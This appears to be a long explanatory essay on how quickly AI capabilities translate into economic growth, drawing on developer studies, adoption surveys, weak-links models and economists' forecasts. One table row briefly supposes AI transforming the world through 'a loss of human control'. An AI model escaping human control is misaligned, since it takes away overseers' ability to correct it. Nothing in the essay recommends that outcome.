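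Matthew Barnett also expects much of the benefit to come from routine work, but sooner. In a podcast discussion, he expected American economic growth to exceed 5% a year within ten to fifteen years, while Erdil expected it to take thirty or more. Barnett pointed out that AI had mastered games, then language, then mathematics, and thought perhaps only one or two big obstacles remained, the main one being to carry out ordinary tasks reliably over many steps.

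Erdil replied that solving one problem tends to reveal another, and that past breakthroughs had relied on growth in computing power that can't continue at the same rate. He cited a puzzle in which one of 16 files contains a password, and if a file is empty, all the lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must be in the last file, but models of the time opened files at random.

On the broad route, slow sectors directly delay transformation. Suppose AI becomes able to do all remote work in 2035, and firms take one year to deploy it in software, five in finance, ten in law and fifteen in government. If each sector pays a quarter of the wages, AI does three-quarters of the work by 2045. If AI arrives in 2030 instead and every lag stays the same, that date moves to 2040. But if the earlier arrival provokes a fight over legal AI that adds two years to the lag in law, the date moves only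 to 2042, a pass-through of 60%. The same fight would hardly affect research inside an AI company.

### Which transformation comes first?

Whether the research route avoids the lag depends on what counts as transformative.

| Definition | Could the research route satisfy it before economic output rises? |
|---|---|
| Someone has developed AI that could transform the world | Yes |
| AI has had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution | Possibly, for example through a new weapon or a loss of human control |
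| World output grows by 20 to 30% a year | No |

Under the first definition, deployment in the economy hardly matters, so if AI capability arrives earlier, transformation arrives earlier by almost as much, unless chips or experiments hold up the research. Under the growth definition, the research route only postpones the wait for deployment. An AI company might have superhuman software, but somebody would still have to build factories and robots, and people would have to let them operate. Like any other deployment lag, that wait could be longer if the software came early.

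Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes the extreme case as a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has only a modest effect on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. In the paper's "turbocharged economy" scenario, AI speeds up growth across many sectors before such progress begins. Forethought doubts that the silent version is likely, because technology rarely advances in such large jumps and today's AI already seems nearly able to change a great deal.

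## What do the data since 2022 show about the lag?

If today's AI can already change a great deal, as Forethought suggests, some of the change should be visible by now. Programmers have had widely used AI tools since 2022, and the public has had ChatGPT since the end of that year. Researchers can therefore compare when AI could first do certain kinds of work with when people started using it for that work.

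If the lag is constant, use should follow capability at a fixed distance in time. If the lag is growing, that distance should widen. Suppose AI can do 5% of some kind of work in 2022 and the share doubles every year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Firms use it for, if the lag stays at two years | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Firms use it for, if the lag grows by a year with each doubling | 5% | about 7% | 10% |

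Even with a constant lag, the gap between the share of work AI could do and the share it does grows from 15 percentage points in 2024 to 60 in 2026. A widening gap may therefore reflect only fast progress. To find out whether the lag itself is growing, one has to compare the date when AI could do a given share of the work, such as 20% in 2024, with the date when firms used it for that share.

### Software

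Software is the best place to look for such dates, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly every change they make. Programmers save their work in small batches called commits. Colleagues review a group of commits, called a pull request, and merge it into the product if they approve it. The team periodically publishes new versions, called releases.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. It compares each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, since by 2025 almost any developer might have been using AI privately. The table shows how much more the AI users produced 21 to 30 weeks after they started.

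| What the AI does | First widely used tool | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the next lines of code | June 2022 | +36% | +10% |
| Edits several files while the programmer watches | February 2025 | +109% | +20% |
| Completes an assigned task alone | May 2025 | +34% | not measured |

Because the gains add up, developers who use all three kinds of tool make about 180% more commits, but they publish only about 30% more releases. The launch dates are at best rough estimates of when AI gained a capability, since a product on the market is affordable but not necessarily reliable.

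The lag was short for these developers. Commits jumped in the first week, fell back as the novelty wore off, and then settled well above their old level. Releases rose more gradually. The later tools don't seem to have taken longer to raise output than the first one, since at the same point after adoption they had raised releases by twice as much. But the average for the later tools depends heavily on Claude Code, whose users published 29% more releases. The estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's agents were close to zero.

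Some of the gain may also come from people trying new tools when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this by applying the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a 23% rise in commits. Even if that whole rise came from the timing of adoption, the same effect would explain only about a fifth of the 109% gain.

The GitHub study covers people who had already started using AI, so it leaves out the time everyone else took to start. Google has published company-wide figures. AI generated more than a quarter of its new code in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and around 30% in April 2025 (Kanchwala, 2026). The share was 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*).

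AI was writing a quarter of Google's new code 28 months after the first widely used autocomplete tool appeared, and three-quarters of it 14 months after the first widely used agents. These lags are rough measures, because Google's engineers mostly use the company's own models, which improved at different times from those tools. The shape of the rise is more informative. A technology that spreads along an ordinary S-curve takes as long to get from a quarter to a half as from a half to three-quarters. Google took about a year for the first step and about six months for the second, and the share hardly moved in the six months before April 2025. Adoption seems to have sped up when the tools got better, which is evidence against an adoption curve fixed in calendar time, like the one in Chen's model.

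The figures come from a company that sells AI, and nobody outside can check what it counts as AI-generated. They also don't measure output. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognize AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of new functions (small units of a program) in the US in the programming language Python. If people had still written as much code by hand as before, there would be 41% more code in total. The dataset published with the paper, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), puts the actual increase in code contributions at 3.6%. Most of what AI wrote apparently replaced code that people would have written anyway.

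In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that teams working on Chrome, advertising and search had used the company's newest model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. The report doesn't give the comparison period, so these figures can't be used to calculate a lag.

Demirer and colleagues looked at output across the industry, using data from GitHub as a whole and the main app stores. Merged pull requests and new projects on GitHub grew along a steady trend from 2019 through 2024, then sped up in early 2025. More than two years of autocomplete had not visibly changed the trend, perhaps because its effect was too small. The table counts from February 2025, when the first widely used coding agent came out.

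| Effect | What happened | Time since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More code on GitHub | Growth sped up in early 2025 | A few months at most |
| More new iPhone apps | From 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026 | Within a year |
| More use of new apps | No increase | Over a year so far |

The lag in the first row looks suspiciously short. Few developers were using agents in early 2025, so something else, such as people copying code from chatbots, probably contributed. The number of new Android apps had also been declining for years, and that decline stopped at about the same time.

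The last row shows ratings or downloads in an app's first three months. The total stayed flat or fell in each of the three big stores, and the share of new iPhone apps that attracted fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Only the second explanation would be a lag, and Demirer and colleagues say they can't separate the two with their data.

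### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the researchers think their results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

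The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The gains followed each developer's first use of AI, and the announcement made little difference. They started at about 12% and reached roughly 50% after three months and 100% after nine.

He and colleagues estimated AI's effect by comparing each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 46% increase, less than the raw doubling. Two stricter methods give only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. We can be fairly confident that AI increased output, but not about how much.

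He et al. found that the gains grew with accumulated use, which suggests that people were learning. But better models came out during the same months, and the study couldn't separate the two effects. Demirer et al. favour better models as the explanation. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gains levelled off for months and then rose sharply after Anthropic released a much stronger model in November 2025. Early users of the 2022 autocomplete tool, whose underlying model didn't change, had no such rise. That comparison isn't decisive, since accepting or rejecting a suggested line takes much less learning than directing an agent.

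If better models explain the growth, the lag for people who already use AI is close to zero. If learning explains it, the lag is around nine months from whenever the tool arrives. Pass-through would be about 100% in both cases. Learning would lengthen the lag only if people had to start learning again with each new generation of tools. The output of this company's developers kept rising through a change of main tool and three major model releases, so they probably didn't have to.

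AI raised output by 44% in the company's software projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an estimate that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may account for some of the difference. Firms that depend on decades-old software might have to wait much longer to benefit from AI, as the owners of older factories did with electric motors.

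The clearest sign of a lag that grows with speed was in code review at a single company, where, as in the regulator's queue, submissions grew faster than the capacity to review them. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month.

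The company dealt with the queue mainly by having AI review pull requests as well. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many pull requests without commenting. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes afterwards, but serious faults can take years to come to light. A software company is free to hand over reviewing in this way, but a hospital that needs a doctor's signature isn't, so a surge in AI output could lengthen the hospital's lag even if it didn't lengthen this company's.

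### The wider economy

Outside software, the dates are much less precise and most of the evidence comes from surveys. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. It had spread faster than personal computers or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. But only 23% of workers had used it for work in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day.

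Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which compiles several such surveys, reports that AI use has mostly kept rising, though some recent surveys show it falling at work. If that fall is real, it would be a bad sign for early impact, because models improved a great deal over the same period. The apparent fall could also come from changes in who answered or in how people understood the question, now that AI is built into ordinary office software.

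Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. For its first two years, the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from about 4% in the autumn of 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about AI use in any business function, and about 18% said yes. Joining the two series would make it look as if adoption had nearly doubled in a few weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share answering yes to the new question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is about six percentage points a year, much slower than the pace at Google.

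*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. If agents raised profits within a few months, firms that started using them in the past year should already have raised that share. So most firms probably take longer than that to profit from agents, or many never will. To tell whether this lag is longer than it was for earlier kinds of AI, we would also need to know how long firms took to profit from chatbots.

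AI may already have affected some people's jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment at 25,000 American firms through payroll records. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. For workers of all ages the gap is small, with growth of 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. If AI is the cause, it took effect within about three and a half years. But a Danish study found the same pattern among young workers whether or not their employers encouraged the use of AI, and another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

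The effect on national output matters most for the argument. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve American indicators that should rise if AI is starting to cause explosive growth, and compares each with its normal range before 2020. In July 2026, six showed nothing unusual, four gave mild evidence and two strong evidence.

The two strong signals are the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both had been rising since long before ChatGPT, and the tracker compares them with their 2010 levels, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the four mild signals concern computing equipment, software and electricity, which the economy needs before AI can affect output much. Growth in output, output per hour and overall efficiency was still within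 its usual range.

A modest effect of AI would be hard to see in those figures. If a quarter of workers save 4% of their time with AI and use that time as productively as the rest, output per hour rises by about 1%. Spread over three years, that adds a third of a percentage point to annual growth, and American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. Firms that are reorganizing could also lower measured productivity for a while, as the J-curve predicts. So the normal productivity figures rule out a large effect by mid-2026 but are compatible with a small one, and with a lag of either five years or thirty.

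### Why recent lags look short

ChatGPT is less than four years old, so nobody can yet have observed a long lag for AI. The same was true of the internet in Comin and Hobijn's data.

Suppose every AI tool has six uses, and the economy takes one year to adopt the first, two years to adopt the second, and so on up to six. The true average lag is then three and a half years. By October 2026, four uses of a tool released in June 2022 would have been adopted, with an average lag of two and a half years. Only one use of a tool released in February 2025 would have been adopted, with a lag of one year. Someone who averaged only the completed lags would wrongly conclude that deployment was getting much faster. The same mistake could hide a growing lag, because the newer tool's average would leave out its slowest uses.

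Comparing tools at the same age would avoid this problem. The GitHub study comes close to doing this, because it measures each generation of tools 21 to 30 weeks after a developer started using it, and it finds the newer tools doing at least as well as the old one. But it counts from when a developer adopts the tool, not from when the tool becomes available, and most of the developers in the study adopted early. The time the slowest half of the industry takes to start could be growing without affecting the result.

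Surveys mostly count users, so they can miss large increases in how much each person uses AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. A developer who used it throughout would have answered yes to a survey in both months. Spending rose about 20-fold over that period, but output rose much less, with pull requests per developer up only about 1.7-fold.

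Finally, most of the results available now are about older models. The developers in the GitHub study started using agents during 2025, and He and colleagues' records end in April 2026. If firms take eighteen months to turn a new model into output, the economic figures for October 2026 reflect the models of April 2025. Comparing October's best model with October's productivity figures would then understate AI's effect, even if every firm was adopting it on schedule.

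### Is the lag growing?

In coding, the lag doesn't seem to be growing. Google's adoption of AI sped up as the tools improved, and developers who adopted agents gained more in the same number of weeks than those who had adopted autocomplete. This evidence is the most favourable to a constant or even shrinking lag, but it comes from the field where AI is easiest to deploy and where many of the customers also build the tools.

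The data are not yet sufficient to answer the question for the economy as a whole. To show that a lag is growing, researchers need to compare at least two capabilities that have had the same effect, and no AI capability has visibly raised national productivity. Even if agents take longer than chatbots to affect profits, that may be because agents are harder to deploy rather than because they arrived early. Nobody can directly observe how long agents would have taken if they had arrived five years later.

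The best indirect test would probably be to repeat the GitHub measurement on developers who start using agents in 2026, when the models are better and far more people are submitting code. If their commits rise by more than the earlier group's 109% but releases rise by less than 20%, reviewers, testers or customers are probably falling behind. If releases also rise by more than 20%, software firms are keeping up with faster progress.

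## Is the economic effect delayed or capped?

American productivity figures still looked ordinary in 2026. AI's effect on output may be late, or it may never be very large. If it is never very large, reaching a capability early helps much less.

Suppose free software would make the economy 2% bigger. If AI makes software free five years early and the deployment lag doesn't change, the extra 2% also comes five years early. But the gain is still 2%, however early it arrives. A lasting limit like this on the size of an effect is a cap. If the effect is capped this way, the economy never grows by 25% a year, so faster AI progress can't make that happen sooner.

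### Weak links

Tasks that stay slow or scarce limit total output, however cheap everything else becomes. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks weak links. For example, a restaurant that automates chopping vegetables can serve a few more meals, but not a thousand times as many, because someone still has to cook and wait tables.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, give a formula for what happens when AI does some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes. Output is multiplied by

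(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of national income (GDP) that now pays for those tasks. The other symbol, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is close to zero, the economy needs tasks in nearly fixed proportions, and extra chopped vegetables are almost worthless. If σ is 1 or more, plenty of one thing can replace any amount of another, and a single free task makes output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

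Suppose AI makes tasks worth half of GDP free and leaves the other half unchanged. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, output rises by a factor of 2^(0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 1.35, an increase of 35%. Output would double if σ were 0.5.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, and everyone moves to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | ×1.01 | ×1.02 | ×1.03 |
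| All cognitive work (a third) | ×1.19 | ×1.5 | ×1.8 |
| Half of GDP | ×1.35 | ×2 | ×2.7 |
| 95% of GDP | ×3.6 | ×20 | ×72 |

The formula keeps the remaining tasks at their old level, as if the people whose work became free all stayed at home. The last column instead assumes that they and their equipment move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, which makes the gain much larger. That is optimistic, since not every accountant can become a nurse, and retraining would take years. But because some workers could move, part of what looks like a cap in the first column is a delay.

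Even the generous figure is small by the growth definition of transformative AI. At 25% a year, output grows 2.7-fold in about four and a half years. Making half of the economy's work free could therefore support that growth rate for less than five years, and only if the work became free that quickly. For the growth to continue, AI would have to keep taking over the remaining tasks.

The argument depends on σ being well below 1, and the evidence for that is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of studies on how easily firms replace workers with machines, which found an average of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These should be upper limits for σ, because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. Computers are a more direct test. Chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that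 pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have grown. Most of this data predates the AI data centre boom, so a lasting rise in the share from now on would count against the weak-links view.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their machines had kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in overall efficiency up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is rough. They asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic", and a lower σ reduces the figure to 57%. The result still suggests that making machines better at what they already do adds little unless they also take on new work. If so, the most valuable benchmark surprises are early successes at tasks AI does badly.

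### Can AI automate the last weak links?

Whether the limit is permanent depends on whether AI eventually learns the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. In the slower one, machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This is a sign that growth has become explosive, but also that the equations no longer describe a real economy.

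Jones and Tonetti also varied whether AI can eventually do every task. Their examples of work that may stay human for decades include calming a confused dementia patient at night and running a kindergarten class. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. If AI can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower future, these paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from today's economic data whether the effect is permanently capped or delayed for a very long time.

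The simulations suggest that the speed of AI progress matters. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's slower case a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In their faster case it comes around 2060, at least forty years earlier. But this requires machines to improve at every task. If only software improves faster, the gain is 1 or 2%.

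Critics mostly accept that weak links slow growth but dispute how long those links will last. Growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, but the blogger Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner (*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, 2026). Davidson and colleagues give a formal version of this objection in a model that *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts with Jones's work. In their model, growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

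History partly supports Jones. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that all those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%. AI could be the next invention that maintains the trend. But none of the earlier ones could do most kinds of human work, and Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth.

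Jones adds that weak links may slow AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner. An AI that is superhuman only at programming can't run the economy, but a criminal could use it to break into the financial system, and damage to one essential part of the economy is very costly. A cap on output therefore does not limit every effect of AI.

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a looser version of the argument, in which the bottlenecks are mostly people and institutions. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, patients would still have to wait for regulators to approve them. Cowen also expects slow-moving sectors such as health care, education and government to make up a growing share of the economy as AI makes everything else cheaper. He guesses that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which over 25 years would make the economy about 13% larger than it would otherwise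 be.

Some of Cowen's bottlenecks only cause delay. A drug regulator can hire more reviewers, and the drugs eventually reach patients. The slow sectors' share of the economy is closer to a cap, because it grows as AI improves. It would stop being a cap if AI became good at teaching and nursing, and if people were willing to let it do those jobs.

### What economists expect

Economists' forecasts are one indication of how widely they share this view. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 who work on policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

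The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, laboratories that largely run themselves make rapid advances in solar cells, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can.
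- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it was adopted, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into organizations might delay its use. AI counted as having an ability only if it could perform as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios therefore roughly fix when AI becomes capable, and leave respondents to judge how long adoption will take and how large the economic effect will be.

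On average the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. So they gave a 61% chance to at least moderate progress, almost the same as the AI experts' 62%. But their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, both for the five years to 2030 and for the five years to 2050, compared with the 2.4% at which the economy had been growing.

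| Group | Growth to 2050, overall forecast | Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | Growth to 2050 if progress is rapid | Range for the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The ranges run from the median respondent's 10th percentile to their 90th, so the typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth around 2050 would exceed 7% if AI progressed rapidly. Even 7% is far below 25%.

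The economists' forecasts of very capable AI and ordinary growth are consistent, because they expected AI to improve a lot but the improvement to have a modest effect. Their median forecasts for growth to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the probabilities they gave each scenario, these average 2.5%.

They also expected more from AI than government and private forecasters do, who typically put growth at about 2.0% over the next few years and 1.7% in the long run. Growth of 3.5% would be almost as fast as in the boom from 1951 to 1973, which averaged 4.1%, partly because the population was growing faster.

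The economists' most common explanation was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Some thought very rapid progress might hurt the economy by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working. The fifth of respondents who forecast the most growth mainly expected breakthroughs in science, and some of them doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

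The sample has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met the criteria for inclusion. The survey classed only two of the 69 economists as well known. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for this changed the results little. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents may have stuck too closely to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently.

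### A delay or a cap?

Most of the reasons the economists give are delays, since companies eventually finish building power stations and learn to use new tools. An ageing population is a separate reason, because it would slow growth with or without AI. But the economists' numbers for 2050 look more like a cap than a delay.

In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The economists expected workers in that scenario to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% by 2050. Yet they expected growth to be only 0.2 percentage points higher in 2050 than in 2030, and their forecasts imply a 2050 economy 25% larger than on their overall forecast. Slow adoption can't explain why they expected such a small economic effect from AI that firms would already have adopted.

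Two things weaken this reading. First, economists also expected many people to leave the workforce if progress was rapid, which holds down total output. Their forecast for growth in output per hour worked rises from 3.2% to 4.0%, a larger increase than for total output. Second, if AI takes forty years, the usual figure for electricity, its main effect would come around 2070, after the period the survey covers. The AI experts' forecast, which rises from 3.7% to 5.3%, looks more like a delayed effect than a capped one.

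The effect of faster progress depends on which economic impact is meant. The median economist's forecast implies that rapid progress makes the economy double about eight years sooner, in 20 years at 3.5% growth rather than 28 years at 2.5%. The same forecast gives no date for growth of 25% a year, however early the capability arrives.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about its effects?

In 2025, METR researcher Tom Cunningham compared published growth forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over future capabilities, and much less over AI's present effects, how fast it would spread, or how well its services could replace people's. If he is right, better evidence on AI progress should settle most of the dispute. If the dispute is mainly about what capable AI does to an economy, surprising benchmark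 results won't change many minds.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring the spread in their respondents' forecasts. The method works as follows:

1. Each economist gave a low, a middle and a high forecast of growth, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set.
2. From these two curves and the probability the economist gave to rapid progress, they calculated the curve the economist must have had in mind for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.
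3. They pooled everyone's curves and calculated the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average.
4. They split the variance into four parts that add up to the total.

| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | To 2030 | To 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Different economists expecting different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
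| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Different economists giving the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists being unsure. The part that comes from disagreement between them is nearly all about AI's effects within a given scenario. Converted back into growth rates, disagreement about AI's effects typically amounts to 0.6 percentage points for growth to 2030, and disagreement about its progress to less than 0.1. The same pattern holds for the share of adults in the workforce, unemployment, household income and inequality.

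The result depends on how large respondents think the effects of rapid AI progress are. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 25%. Their overall forecasts are 2.05% and 2.25%, so their disagreement about AI hardly matters. If both instead expected growth of 30% after rapid progress, the same disagreement would produce forecasts of 3.4% and 9%, a gap of 5.6 percentage points. Karger and colleagues' sample contained few people who expected anything like 30%, so disagreement about progress could have little effect on the overall forecasts.

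That largely reconciles the two findings, because Cunningham was comparing a wider range of views. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in overall efficiency, based on the limited set of tasks he thinks firms will realistically automate soon. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. These views concern different AI systems, and Karger and colleagues accept that such views are partly compatible. When economists are all told to imagine the same AI, their disagreements will be about other things.

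The table also doesn't fully separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects. The method combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which is more likely as disagreement about effects. Economists disagreed most on this question, and the middle half gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. But growth differs by only 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios, so a gap that wide changes the overall forecast by about a quarter of a point. The middle half of overall forecasts spans a full point, so this is unlikely to overturn the result for 2030.

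The problem is more serious for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the next twenty years open. Two economists who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI by 2050, and the method treats this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have pictured different systems under the same label. Respondents' written answers suggest that those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robots.

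There is one direct piece of evidence on whether news about AI changes economic forecasts. In February 2026, a separate Forecasting Research Institute panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the main survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were hardly different. That fits Karger and colleagues' view better than Cunningham's, although the panel and the survey had different participants.

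### Did respondents imagine AI doing all the work?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only when machines can do everything. The rapid scenario falls just short of that, and the economists' other forecasts suggest that few of them imagined AI replacing labour altogether. If progress was rapid, they expected unemployment of 6% in 2050 and 55% of adults in the workforce, down from 62%. They expected care and service jobs to employ 57% of the workforce, up from 46%, and workers to receive 45% of national income. In such an economy, AI helps most workers, and people move into the jobs that remain, as the weak-links argument predicts.

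The economists may have considered full replacement of human workers and rejected it. People may prefer a human nurse or teacher even if a machine is as good, and that kind of weak link would remain however much AI improved. But if they didn't consider full replacement, their forecasts are weak evidence of what would happen if AI could do every job. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two economists who did consider it, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Korinek has modelled a world with such AI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse.

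AI companies' revenue growth mainly challenges the lowest forecasts of AI's economic effect. Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. With GDP at around $30 trillion, that is about $450 billion a year. If the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025, tripled every year, it would reach about $820 billion by the end of 2028. Customers wouldn't keep paying that much for something worth less to them, so anyone who believes the projection has to expect revenue growth to slow soon.

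Revenue growth may well slow down, and revenue isn't the same as extra output. Many of the customers are outside the United States. A firm that spends $1 million on AI and saves $1 million in wages hasn't produced anything more, and the economy gains only if the people who lost those wages find other useful work. The economists' forecast for rapid progress fits the revenue trend much more easily, because one extra percentage point of growth for three years would add roughly $900 billion to annual output. Strong revenue would be good evidence against an effect of only 1.5% by 2035, but it isn't yet enough to tell growth of 3.5% from growth of 25%.
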